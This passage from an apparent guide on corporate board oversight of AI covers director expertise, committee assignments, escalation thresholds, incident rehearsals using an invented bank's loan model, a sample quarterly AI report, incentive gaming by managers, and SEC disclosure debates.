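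An expert director's knowledge will also become outdated. Someone who left a technical job in 2020 may know classifiers well but have never worked with an agent based on a language model. AI is a broad field, and someone who has built chatbots may know little about testing credit models. The expert directors in the cybersecurity study similarly said that general technology experience does not make someone a security expert.

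Suitable candidates are scarce, but boards are not searching very hard either. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 71% of directors said their board needed stronger AI skills, but only 27% rated specialized expertise as very important in choosing the next director, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture. Lowry and colleagues mention a Fortune 100 company, in an industry especially exposed to cyberattacks, that had recently added directors and still had no cyber expert on its board.

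Some directors think a specialist would waste a seat if she could not contribute to other business. One told researchers that directors are "in the judgment business", not the expertise business. The SEC accepted part of this argument when it dropped its plan to make companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. But a director who cannot understand a test result can base her judgment only on the person presenting it.

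### Training, advisers and independent tests

Boards can get expertise without appointing an expert as a director. In a foreword to MSCI's report, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors lists as options training for the whole board, regular reports from an independent expert, and combinations of these with an expert director. Several investors MSCI consulted thought that a minimum level of knowledge among all directors might matter more than having one specialist.

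Training is the cheapest option, but many boards do little of it. The National Association of Corporate Directors found that only 17% of boards had an AI education plan, according to Axios. Several experts in the cybersecurity study doubted that short courses could prepare directors for real oversight. Such courses probably can't produce experts, but even a day's training can teach a director to read a table of errors and notice that it leaves out a group of applicants. The training should use the company's own systems and reports. At least some of it should come from people outside the team that runs those systems, or the board will again be learning what to look for from the executives it oversees.

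An outside adviser can bring more current knowledge than a director who left technical work years ago, and is easier to replace. But she has no vote, and some experts told Lowry and colleagues that relying on consultants can amount to outsourcing oversight. These experts also doubted that directors without expertise could decide what work to request or judge its quality. The board can reduce these problems by hiring the adviser itself, choosing someone who sells nothing else to management, and hearing her objections before management replies.

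Independent testing gives the board a measurement as well as an opinion. The bank's risk committee could hire a firm to run the loan model on 2,000 past applications, including 300 from the rural district, and compare its decisions with what the borrowers later did. The sample would have to include past borrowers whom the model would now refuse. Directors without technical knowledge can contribute, because someone who knows the bank's customers may know better than a programmer which errors would hurt most. In Morgan Stanley's April 2026 survey of 200 executives involved in AI governance, only 41% said their company had formal model testing fully in place.

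Each option still requires something from the other directors:

| Option | The minimum every other director must be able to do |
|---|---|
| An expert director | Read the same reports as the expert, ask her to explain her view in plain words, and disagree with her |
| Training for all | Interpret error rates for the company's main systems, and say when an answer has not addressed the question |
| An outside adviser | Write down what the board wants to know, and check that the adviser answered it and does not depend on management for work |
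| Independent tests | Choose the harms to test for, set the acceptable error rate before seeing results, and decide what happens if the system fails |

The right combination depends on how much the company relies on AI. The investors who met with MSCI suggested judging a board's oversight relative to how aggressively the company deploys AI. A retailer that uses AI to summarize meetings can probably manage with some training for directors and a list of its AI systems. A bank that lets a model decide most of its loans should commission independent tests whether or not it has an expert director. If the bank also plans to let AI agents release the money, it has a good case for appointing a director who has tested such systems, as long as the other directors keep reading the reports.

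## Committees, reporting lines and the board's AI report

Directors need to receive AI test results as well as understand them. Whether the results reach them depends on which directors are responsible for AI, who reports to those directors, and what the reports contain.

### Four places to put AI oversight

A board can oversee AI as a whole or give the job to its audit, risk or technology committee.

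| Who oversees AI | What the board gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Every director hears about AI alongside strategy and budgets | Time is short, and no director has a particular duty to prepare |
| Audit committee | Experience with controls, and a direct line to internal audit | The agenda is already full, and the business case may get little attention |
| Risk committee | AI limits sit beside limits on bad loans and fraud, and the chief risk officer already attends | Few companies outside finance have one, and harm to customers can look small next to loan losses |
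| Technology committee | More time, and often the directors who know the subject best | Members may grow attached to projects they helped choose, and internal audit usually reports elsewhere |

Boards usually assign AI oversight to the audit committee, though it may have the least time to spare. In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026), 57% of audit partners, the accountants who lead companies' outside audits, named AI governance as one of the biggest challenges for audit committees. Cybersecurity came second at 51%. Grant Thornton's *The audit committee brief* reports that audit committees at large London-listed companies are taking on more subjects, often without changing their structure. A committee that met eight times a year and gave AI 20 minutes each time would have 2 hours and 40 minutes a year for it.

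Corporate Board Member's *The Board's New AI Mandate* reports a warning that adding AI to an already overloaded agenda exposes directors to Caremark claims, and advice to set up a technology or data committee instead. The practical advice is sound, but the legal risk seems overstated, because overloaded directors are usually careless at worst and Delaware courts require bad faith.

A technology committee has more time, but it may not spend that time on harm. Henderson (2026) writes in *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* that technology committees at financial companies are likely to focus on strategy, trends and investments. A bank's committee could therefore approve every AI budget without ever asking whom the loan model refuses. Henderson also describes an industrial company that dissolved its technology committee and gave the subject to the full board because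 technology had become so important to its strategy. That can work well when most directors know the technology, but a full board has many other things to discuss. Only about a quarter of directors discuss AI at every meeting, according to the global survey in Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*.

Some boards split oversight among several committees. One insurance company in Henderson's article gave technology risk to its audit and risk committee, digital investments to its finance committee, and technology acquisitions to a third committee. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* describes a similar arrangement at the defense company Lockheed Martin, where the full board has the main responsibility and separate committees look at AI in accounting, AI in classified programs, and the training of AI developers in ethical principles. Splitting the work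 makes use of what each committee knows, but it can leave some problems with no committee responsible for them. At the insurer, it isn't obvious which committee would hear about a claims model that treats older customers unfairly. A board that splits the work should name one committee to handle whatever the others' charters leave out.

At the bank that bought a loan model, the risk committee is probably the best committee to oversee AI, because the chief risk officer already reports to it. The audit committee could use internal audit, which reports to it, to check that the figures the risk committee receives are true. One director should sit on both committees. A retailer with no risk committee could reasonably use its audit committee, provided it removes something else from that committee's agenda.

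The board should also check which committees its directors with AI knowledge sit on. Morgan Stanley found that only 46% of the S&P 500's non-executive directors with AI skills belong to an audit committee. A company that assigns AI oversight to its audit committee out of habit may exclude its one AI expert from that work.

### How many boards have assigned the job

Most US companies choose how much to disclose about who oversees AI, so the published counts measure disclosure as much as practice. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* examined 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. By July 2025, 40% of the 80 had disclosed assigning AI oversight to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. Of the 80 companies, 21% named the audit committee and 25% named another committee, so about 6% named both.

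ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found a much lower figure in a much larger sample. Of the 3,048 US companies it covered in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500, 245 (8%) disclosed any board oversight of AI.

Some evidence comes from surveys of directors. The *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), has answers from 146 people who serve public-company boards. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, published with the Center for Audit Quality in September 2026, draws on close to 250 audit committee members.

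| Source | Sample | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | 8% disclose board oversight of AI |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% disclose it, 34% through a committee and 20% through the full board |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | To July 2025 | 40% disclose giving AI to a committee |
| NACD | 146 people serving public-company boards | 2025 | 27% have written AI into committee charters |
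| Deloitte | Close to 250 audit committee members | 2026 | 82% call their oversight of AI governance "emerging or limited" |

Company size probably explains most of the gap between 8% and 54%, since the ISS sample includes many small companies. Some boards also oversee AI without disclosing it, and others may have added a line to a charter and done little else. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarizes a Conference Board survey of 130 executives at large companies. Audit committees were still the most common choice for overseeing AI, but technology committees had become more common in that role since 2023.

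In the NACD survey, most respondents said their boards had set aside time for AI, but only 6% said their boards had set metrics for management's reports on it. Many boards seem to be discussing AI without having decided what they need to know about it. In EY's sample, only 9% of companies disclosed how often management reports to the board on AI, compared with 99% for cybersecurity, where the SEC requires companies to describe how the board learns about the risk.

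### How a warning gets lost

Suppose a data engineer at the bank notices one Monday that the loan model is using out-of-date income figures for a rural district. She opens a ticket but marks it low priority because nothing has crashed. Her manager reads it on Thursday and spends two weeks making sure the problem is real before he bothers anyone with it.

The head of lending hears about the fault on day 18. She has promised the chief executive a lower cost per loan, and she describes it as a data-quality issue that her team will fix in the next software release. Risk staff read this in her monthly report on day 30 and ask how many applicants the fault affects. Nobody has counted, and the two teams spend ten days disagreeing about how to count them. On day 40 the chief risk officer adds the fault to a list of 14 open items and marks it amber. The papers for the quarterly committee meeting have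 already gone out, so the directors won't see the item until the next set, on about day 130.

If the release slips and the model refuses eight sound applicants every working day, it will have refused about 740 by then. The total passed 50 on day 9, and the bank's rule requires staff to report an error to the chief risk officer at that point. Only the engineer and her manager knew about the fault that day, and neither was counting the refusals.

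The delays in this example came from people who wanted to be certain, and the warning grew milder each time someone summarized it, though nobody lied. Real cases can be worse. In May 2015, managers at the US bank Wells Fargo told a board committee that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over abusive sales practices. An inquiry for the independent directors later found that they did not learn that the total was about 5,300 until the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016.

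A warning can also reach the chair but not the rest of the board. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on evidence from faulty accounting software. In 2016 its chair, Tim Parker, received a barrister's review that raised questions about the prosecutions. He followed legal advice not to show it to the other directors.

### Shortening the route

Someone has to be responsible for acting on a warning about AI. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports a survey of security chiefs in which 15% to 19%, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Elsewhere, the accountable executive was most often the chief information security officer at companies with revenue below $1 billion, the chief information officer at those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a head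 of AI at larger ones. Even among the largest companies, only 22% had given the job to a head of AI.

In the Conference Board survey, 52% of companies had a central AI council, and 12% had no formal coordination. A council can agree on policy, but engineers need a specific person they can call, so each high-risk system still needs a named executive.

The bank could send any ticket about a high-risk system to risk staff and the engineer's manager at the same time. Risk staff, who have no lending target, would decide how serious it is. The engineer's original words should stay attached as the report moves up, so the chief risk officer can compare "the model is using last year's incomes" with "data-quality issue". This would produce some false alarms, and managers would dislike losing the chance to check first.

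The chief risk officer needs to be able to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Federal rules already require the chief risk officer of a large US bank holding company to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. But direct access is of little use if using it looks hostile. It helps if every committee meeting includes a private session with the chief risk officer or the head of internal audit, with no other executive present, because then nobody has to ask for one. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet separately with internal auditors from time to time.

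In a private session with the chief risk officer, directors can ask what she removed from the report and who asked her to remove it, or which system she would switch off if the decision were hers alone. Asking only whether there is anything they should know can waste the session, because it is easy to answer "no."

Whistleblowing channels are for cases where the usual reporting lines fail. The audit committee of a US-listed company must give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting, but a faulty loan model usually isn't an accounting matter. Federal whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, so an engineer who reports a harmful but legal model may have only the company's policy to protect her. That policy should explicitly cover AI faults, include contractors, and let reports go straight to a committee chair. The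 committee can check whether the policy works by asking, a year later, what happened to the careers of the people who used it.

### What internal audit can check

Internal auditors review systems too late to catch most faults. They work from an annual plan that the audit committee approves, and might review a given system only once every three years. They are useful because they tell the board whether people in the first two lines are doing what they say.

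Auditors could start by checking the bank's list of AI systems. Morgan Stanley found that only 41% of the executives it surveyed had a complete inventory of AI models with a named owner for each. Auditors can pick 20 AI products from the bank's invoices and network records and check how many are listed. If six are missing, every other figure in the board's report is incomplete.

They can also rerun a test from the original data to check the result management reported. The most revealing exercise may be to trace an old warning from the first ticket to the board paper, noting when each person received it and how the wording changed. In the loan-model example, an auditor would find the 40 days and the word "amber".

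Few internal audit teams have people who can test a language model, so the audit committee may need to pay for outside specialists. It should also make sure that the auditors do not design the controls, because they would later have to judge their own work. Someone needs to be responsible for passing the audit committee's findings to whichever committee oversees AI. Otherwise, a technology committee could keep endorsing a system without knowing that internal audit has criticized it.

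### When to wake the chair

Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, argues that boards need documented escalation thresholds because people overlook AI failures that are ambiguous. The bank already sends errors that affect more than 50 applicants to the chief risk officer and those above 500 to the chair of the risk committee. Numbers alone would miss a single catastrophic error, so a fuller version would look like this:

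| | Risk staff, in the weekly log | Chief risk officer, within a day | Chair of the risk committee, within 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to any one person | Inconvenience | A loss above $500, or a wrongly refused loan | A loss above $10,000, or any threat to someone's home, job or safety |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it the same day | Undoing it takes longer or needs the customer's help | Nobody can undo it |
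| People affected | Up to 50 (when no other row applies) | More than 50 | More than 500 |
| Law | No breach suspected | A breach is possible | A breach is likely, or a regulator has asked |
| Agents | A control blocked an action outside the agent's limits | The agent changed a record it should not have | The agent made a payment outside its limits |

The most serious answer in any row determines who is told. If the model scores 12 applicants lower because they are women, the case goes to the chair under the law row, even though the number is small. If staff still don't know the answer to a row after a day, they should treat it as one level worse. That rule gives managers a reason to count quickly, which nobody had in the earlier example.

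The time limit for reporting should start when someone first suspects a problem. If it starts when someone confirms one, a manager can delay a report for weeks by continuing to investigate. The figures are guesses, and the bank can improve them by applying the table to last year's log. If 60 cases would have reached the chair, she would soon stop reading them, and if none would have, the thresholds are probably too high.

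The chair's job in the first 36 hours is to ask whether the system is still running, who made that decision, and when the rest of the committee should be told. She is not being asked to fix the problem.

### Rehearsing an AI incident

In EY's sample, 58% of companies disclosed that they run simulations or similar exercises for cyberattacks, up from 3% in 2019. Brown warns that many boards assume an AI incident will look like a cyberattack and may therefore rehearse for the wrong thing. After an AI failure, he expects people to ask why the company let the system act as it did, rather than how quickly it responded, which is what they ask after a break-in. He suggests that an AI exercise test the escalation triggers, the committee's decisions and the state of the records.

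The bank could rehearse a failure of the agent that releases loans. Someone outside the lending department, perhaps an internal auditor, writes the scenario and keeps it secret. The head of lending, the chief risk officer, a lawyer, an engineer who runs the agent, and the person who answers customers' calls gather in one room. The chair of the risk committee stays at home and can be reached by phone.

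The exercise starts at ten past four on a Friday. A customer has called to say that her loan arrived twice. Twenty minutes later, the auditor hands out a second sheet. The agent has paid 16 loans twice, in 32 payments of about $15,000 each. The total is $480,000, just under the bank's daily cap of $500,000, so the cap has not stopped the payments. At five o'clock, the supplier mentions that it updated the model on Thursday. By half past five, two customers have spent the extra money.

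Managers will probably disagree about whether the thresholds were met. Sixteen people is far below 50, and every payment was under the cap, but the agent had no authority to pay anyone twice, so some managers may count the second payments as outside its limits. It is better to find this gap in the wording during a rehearsal than during a real incident.

The auditor times how long the group takes to stop the agent and to reach the chair. Someone should actually halt a test copy of the agent and dial the number on the contact list, because people in exercises tend to say "we would switch it off" without knowing how. The group must also find the paper that approved the agent, with its test results and the reason for choosing that cap. If finding it takes two days, the board would have trouble answering Brown's question.

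The exercise scenario should be hard enough that something goes wrong. Directors should make only the decisions they would make in a real incident, such as whether to tell the other directors that night or whether the agent may restart on Monday. Within a month, the committee should receive a list of what went wrong, with the person responsible and a due date for each repair.

### A one-page report

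NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need, and directors wanted more about emerging trends. In the Center for Audit Quality's *More Perspectives from the Audit Committee* (2026), better presentations were audit committee members' top suggestion for improving their meetings. Directors already have plenty to read, and a longer slide deck would not help with either problem.

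The table below is an invented quarterly report to the bank's risk committee. A high-risk system is one that can refuse a customer something important, move money, or break the law if it goes wrong. Write access lets an agent change records or make payments instead of only reading. Each agent counts as one system.

| | This quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 64 | 57 |
| High, medium and low risk | 8, 19 and 37 | 9, 17 and 31 |
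| High-risk systems tested in the past year | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Incidents | 1, affecting 340 customers | 3, affecting 410 customers |
| Near misses | 2 | 11 |
| Loan refusals that staff overruled | 30 of 6,000 (0.5%) | 140 of 5,600 (2.5%) |
| Fixes past their deadline | 3 | 7 |
| Agents with write access | 11 | 5 |
| Supplier changes to high-risk systems | 3, of which staff retested 1 | 1, which staff retested |

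Most boards would be pleased with this page because testing has reached 100% and incidents, near misses and overdue fixes are all down. The only figures that look worse are near the bottom.

The 100% is the most misleading figure. Last quarter the bank had tested eight of its nine high-risk systems, and now it has tested eight of eight, so one system is no longer counted as high-risk. A director should ask which one it was, why it is no longer counted, and whether it was the one that nobody had tested.

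Suppose management answers that it was a tool that freezes accounts over suspected fraud. Risk staff had never tested it, and in August they moved it to medium risk, reasoning that an employee can always unfreeze an account. That reasoning has some merit, but a customer could still be unable to pay her rent for four days. The change also raised the testing figure without any new testing.

The last row shows that suppliers changed three of the eight systems during the quarter and staff retested only one. The other two passed their tests in versions that the bank no longer uses. If the fraud tool goes back on the list, the bank has tested the current version of six of its nine high-risk systems, or 67%.

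The drop in near misses is also suspicious, because reports fell from 11 to 2 while the bank added seven systems. Either the systems improved sharply or people stopped reporting. The director could ask for the reports by department, and whether anything happened to the people who filed last quarter's 11. If one branch had filed eight of them and then lost its manager, that would suggest people had stopped reporting.

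Loan officers overruled 2.5% of the loan model's refusals last quarter and 0.5% this quarter. The drop could mean that the model has improved or that the officers have stopped checking it. To find out which, the director should ask for the model's results on a fixed set of test cases and the share of planted errors that the officers caught.

A board's AI report might show that overdue fixes fell from seven to three, but managers can lower that number by moving deadlines. It is better for directors to ask how many days ago each fault was found and which faults still affect customers.

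Eleven AI agents can now change records or move money, up from five. The bank has only eight high-risk systems, so at least three of these agents must have a lower rating. The number is probably higher, because some high-risk systems, such as the loan model, are not agents. The director should ask which of the eleven can make payments, what each one's daily cap is, and who approved the six new ones. These may be the most important questions on the page, because an agent can do damage before the next report.

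A director with ten minutes could ask only about the missing ninth system and the six new agents. Both questions come from comparing rows and require no technical knowledge.

The page should also include a few sentences written by the chief risk officer. She should name the system with the worst test result, say what worries her, and list the launches planned for the next quarter, such as letting the agent release loans under $5,000 from January. Internal audit could check two rows each quarter against the original records, without telling management in advance which two. This would take an auditor a few days and make it riskier to present any figure as better than it is.

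### When managers are paid by the number

Measures become less reliable when people have a reason to improve them. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and it is usually called Goodhart's law. The share of systems tested, for example, is a useful measure because it normally rises only when staff run more tests. Once a bonus depends on it, managers will look for other ways to raise it, some of them easier than testing.

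Wells Fargo is the standard banking example of a measure that became unreliable once staff were pressed to meet targets for it. The bank judged branches by how many products each customer held, which had been a fair sign of customer satisfaction. Under that pressure, staff raised the number by opening as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may never have authorized.

Companies are starting to link executive pay to AI. In EY's sample, 31% of companies mentioned AI in connection with executive pay in 2025, up from 25% the year before. That figure counts any mention of AI, so it could include bonuses for launching systems as well as for making them safe.

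Managers can easily cheat on each row of the bank's report by reclassifying an untested system, running easier tests, discouraging staff from reporting near misses, or extending deadlines. Paying managers for fewer near misses is probably the worst incentive, because it rewards them for not reporting the events that would have warned the board.

Pay should still take safety into account. If the head of lending earns a bonus for making loans cheaper but nothing for making them sound, she will focus on making them cheaper. The bank could instead make safety a condition of the bonus. She would lose part of it if an audit found that she had misreported a fault or launched a system without the required test, but nothing for reporting a problem herself. This takes judgment, and she may think it unfair, but it is harder to game than a percentage.

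The report should also pair measures, showing the share of systems tested next to the number of systems whose rating has changed, and the number of near misses next to the number of people who reported them. A manager can still manipulate both measures in a pair, but doing so takes more effort and leaves more traces than manipulating one.

### Decisions the board should keep

Some decisions set the terms on which everyone else works, and the board should not let management make those alone. For the bank, a short list might be enough:

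- which uses of AI the bank will not allow, however profitable they are;
- how much error, loss and difference between groups it will accept from high-risk systems;
- what counts as high risk, an incident or a near miss, and any change to those definitions;
- the first time an agent may take a kind of action that nobody can undo;
- whether a high-risk system may restart after an incident serious enough to reach the committee chair;
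- who leads internal audit, and what that person earns.

The third item would have brought the fraud tool to the committee's attention, because risk staff would have had to ask the committee before changing the definition of high risk in August. Staff would still decide whether each system meets the definition, but the report should list every move out of the high-risk tier.

A loan officer, an engineer or a risk analyst should be able to stop a high-risk system without asking permission, and should face no blame for a false alarm. Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it, because by then the people who want it back will have had time to convince themselves that the problem was minor.

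Management should choose the supplier, set the cut-off score within the board's limits, and decide how to run the tests. A board that also reserves those decisions will slow the bank down and find it hard to criticize choices it made itself. Even a short list of reserved decisions causes delays when directors meet six times a year. The bank can't stop lending for two months while it waits for a meeting, so the risk committee should be able to decide on a restart by phone within two days, using a written case from management and a separate opinion from the chief risk officer.

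Directors also need to decide how far to use AI in their own work. Jørgensen reports that 49% of directors are reviewing which board decisions should remain "human-led". Directors could reasonably use a language model to compare this quarter's report with the last one and detect that a ninth system is no longer listed. They would still have to decide for themselves whether a four-day freeze on someone's account is a medium risk.

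## What companies tell investors about AI

A bank's shareholders depend on what it publishes about AI, because they never see the AI report that its risk committee receives each quarter. US securities law leaves much of this disclosure to the bank's judgment of what investors would consider important.

### Where AI appears in company filings

A US-listed company can discuss AI in three main documents. Its annual report, Form 10-K, describes the business and its results and includes a section on "risk factors", which lists what could make the investment go badly. The proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting, covers the directors, the board's role in overseeing risk, and any shareholder proposals. Companies use Form 8-K to disclose important events between regular reports. It has an item for cyber incidents but none for AI, so a company that wants to report an AI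 failure would often have to use the voluntary item for other events.

Much of what companies tell investors depends on whether it is material. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, and courts apply the same test to decisions about buying and selling shares. In 1988 the Court said that, for events that may never happen, the test should consider both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. A 5% chance that a regulator will ban a bank's loan model could be material if the model decides most of the bank's loans, while a $50,000 loss that is sure to happen would not be.

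A company does not have to publish every material fact. It must disclose one if an SEC rule requires it, or if leaving it out would make the company's other statements misleading. A bank that has called its loan model fair therefore has less freedom to keep a bad test result private than one that has never mentioned the model's accuracy, which gives companies a reason to keep their statements vague.

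### How many large companies acknowledge AI risks

In their study of AI risks in public documents, discussed earlier, Saeri and colleagues selected the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages about 24 risks. A person then checked the result for each company and each risk. The test was lenient because a company passed if it recognized that a risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

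Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate 62%, plus or minus about eight points.

Thirteen of the largest 100 companies develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems acting against the goals or values of the people who design or use them. This comparison covers only 13 companies and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew their sample and have both published a good deal about misalignment.

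The results for risks closer to a deployer's daily work matter more to most boards. Only 18% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged that AI systems may perform unreliably. Only 4% acknowledged that a system may work worse for some groups than others, as the model in the loan example did for rural applicants. Companies in more vulnerable sectors acknowledged more risks. But when experts had judged a company's sector "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, the company still did not acknowledge it 77% of the time.

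Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. For example, a bank may tell investors that it has an AI ethics committee but not what the committee is supposed to prevent.

The researchers may have missed some documents. They emailed 178 companies to ask, and 16 replied. Whether a passage acknowledges a risk is also partly a matter of opinion, and the people who checked the language model's work often disagreed with one another.

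### Why another count found 83%

The Conference Board found that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, which seems to contradict the MIT figures. In an older count that falls in between, the software company Arize AI found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their latest annual reports in 2024, according to *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a Social Science Research Council paper by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025).

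| Count | Companies | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2025 | Disclosing AI as a risk | 83% |
| Arize AI, cited by Strauss and colleagues | Fortune 500, 2024 | Naming AI as a risk factor | 56% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 100 largest in the world, early 2026 | Acknowledging at least one of 24 specific risks | 68% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1,000 largest in the world, early 2026 (estimate) | Same | 38% |

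Some of the difference comes from the choice of companies. Every S&P 500 company must publish a list of risk factors, and its lawyers have an incentive to make it long. More than half of the companies in the MIT sample are based outside the United States, where the rules differ.

The definition of a risk probably matters more. A company can list "Our competitors may adopt AI faster than we do" as a risk factor, but it matches none of the 24 risks, which describe harm that AI can do to people, institutions or other systems. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier study that found companies' annual reports to the SEC discuss AI mainly as a legal and competitive concern. Both counts can therefore be right, with most large US companies warning investors that AI could hurt the company and far fewer mentioning how their AI could hurt anyone else. Confirming this would require applying both methods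 to the same companies.

### The advisory committee's proposal

In December 2025, a committee of outside advisers who represent investors at the SEC voted 14 to two, with two abstentions, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Companies would have to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe how the board oversees AI, if it does, and report how they use AI. Where the effects are material, they would report the effects on internal operations, such as job cuts, separately from the effects on customers.

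According to Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee wanted to fit these requirements into existing disclosure items and give companies up to a year to prepare. The committee called current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent" and cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies see AI as a material risk but only 40% provide AI-related disclosures. That gap is hard to interpret because outsiders mostly learn what a company considers material by reading its disclosures.

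The two members who voted no objected to the extra procedural burden and thought the proposal clashed with the SEC's aim of reducing disclosure, according to Shibolet's *SEC IAC Approves AI Disclosure Recommendations*. The D&O Diary quotes one of them as saying that the recommendations were "headed in the exact opposite direction as the Commission".

In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) told the committee that the SEC should not write detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. He argued that existing rules already let companies explain how AI affects their results, whether it is a material risk, and how it fits their business model. Commissioner Peirce worried that having to describe board oversight "could nudge companies to set up a superfluous AI oversight function".

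Peirce's worry is reasonable for a retailer that uses AI to summarize meetings, but less so for a bank whose model decides most of its loans, where AI oversight would hardly be superfluous. Atkins's argument depends on companies applying the general rules well. The MIT results suggest that many don't, at least for harm to outsiders, though Atkins could answer that the rules were meant to inform investors, not to cover such harm.

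The blog Radical Compliance predicted in *Call for More Corporate Disclosure on AI* that the SEC would clarify in some way in 2026 what companies should say. No AI disclosure rule or guidance along the committee's lines seems to have appeared by early December. The SEC has turned to enforcement instead. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, amid worries about a market bubble and circular deals between AI companies (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He named no companies. He said his main concern was that "people are making accurate disclosures about material information".

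### Lessons from cyber incident reports

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to handle AI disclosure the way it handled cybersecurity disclosure. The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule requires yearly disclosures and prompt incident reports, and they note that years of guidance had prepared companies for it. They propose the same two kinds of disclosure for AI, starting with guidance and backed by enforcement.

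Under the proposal, a company would decide whether to report an AI incident by its effect on the business, whatever the technology involved. The paper's examples include a model that misprices loans, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of a supplier's model. This is sensible because a rule based on technical features would soon be out of date.

Researchers collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI. They used a language model to classify the tone of the 7,440 with enough text, and it labeled 67% positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral. Most of the filings concerned business deals and financial results. These results fit the complaint that companies publicize good news about AI and keep quiet about failures, but they are not strong evidence for it. Form 8-K exists partly to announce deals, and a company that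 had no serious AI failures would also file only good news.

The paper says the cyber rule "seems to have worked" because companies now report incidents faster and in a more comparable form. The banking associations that want the rule repealed say investors learn little from it. Neither side has shown whether the rule led to fewer breaches.

A rule for listed companies would also not cover many AI developers, because they are private. Since 2012, US law has let a company have up to 2,000 shareholders of record, up from 500, before it must publish regular reports. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people can count as one shareholder. Researchers have proposed counting the people behind such vehicles and capping how much a company can raise privately. For now, a bank that buys a model from a private developer has no annual report to check for the developer's finances or legal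 troubles, so it has to ask for that information in the contract.

### What a materiality test misses

Even a perfectly enforced AI rule could leave out the people AI harms. Suppose the faulty loan model wrongly refuses 740 applicants, and each loan would have earned the bank $600. The bank loses $444,000, which is less than 0.06% of an annual profit of $800 million. Accountants often use 5% of profit as a first rough test of materiality, and the bank would have to wrongly refuse almost 67,000 people to reach that threshold.

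The calculation also leaves out what the applicants lost. One may have had to borrow from a payday lender at several times the interest rate, and another may have closed a shop. Those losses count toward materiality only if they harm the bank through a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity.

Small sums can still be material. SEC staff have warned since 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, and a reasonable investor might care a lot about 12 refusals if they showed that the bank was knowingly breaking discrimination law. But if the error is legal and nobody traces it to the bank, the bank can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. Investors who own shares in hundreds of companies may still be affected, because a district that loses access to credit may buy less from other companies they own. That broader interest carries little weight in the legal test, which is based on what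 matters to investors in one company.

### Exaggerated claims

Companies also exaggerate how much AI they use or how well it works, usually to attract investors. This is called "AI washing." In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay $400,000 in total over false or misleading claims about their use of AI, as EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) recounts. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people were stepping in on most orders.

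Shareholders also bring securities class actions over false or misleading statements about AI. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of seven such suits in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the part of 2025 it covered. They call the rise "near exponential", but three numbers are too few to show that. Still, the suits have clearly become more common.

A company can also be sued for playing down AI's effects. Reddit's shareholders allege that the company understated the damage from AI at Google, which sends Reddit many of its visitors. The D&O Diary uses the case to argue that the advisory committee's proposal was too narrow, because it covered only a company's own use of AI. Other people's use of AI could also harm a bank, for example if criminals used it to imitate customers' voices.

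Warning investors that something bad "could" happen does not always protect a company. US appeals courts have held that such a warning can mislead investors if the event has already happened. A bank that writes "our models may produce errors" a month after finding 740 wrong refusals risks misleading investors if the errors turn out to be material.

Directors can prevent many misleading public claims about AI by asking for the evidence behind each one. SEC staff said in 2024 that they would look at whether a company had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. If the chief executive plans to tell investors that AI has halved the time it takes to approve a loan, someone outside the lending department should first check the figure, including whether it leaves out applications that the system passed to a person.

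### How investors vote on AI

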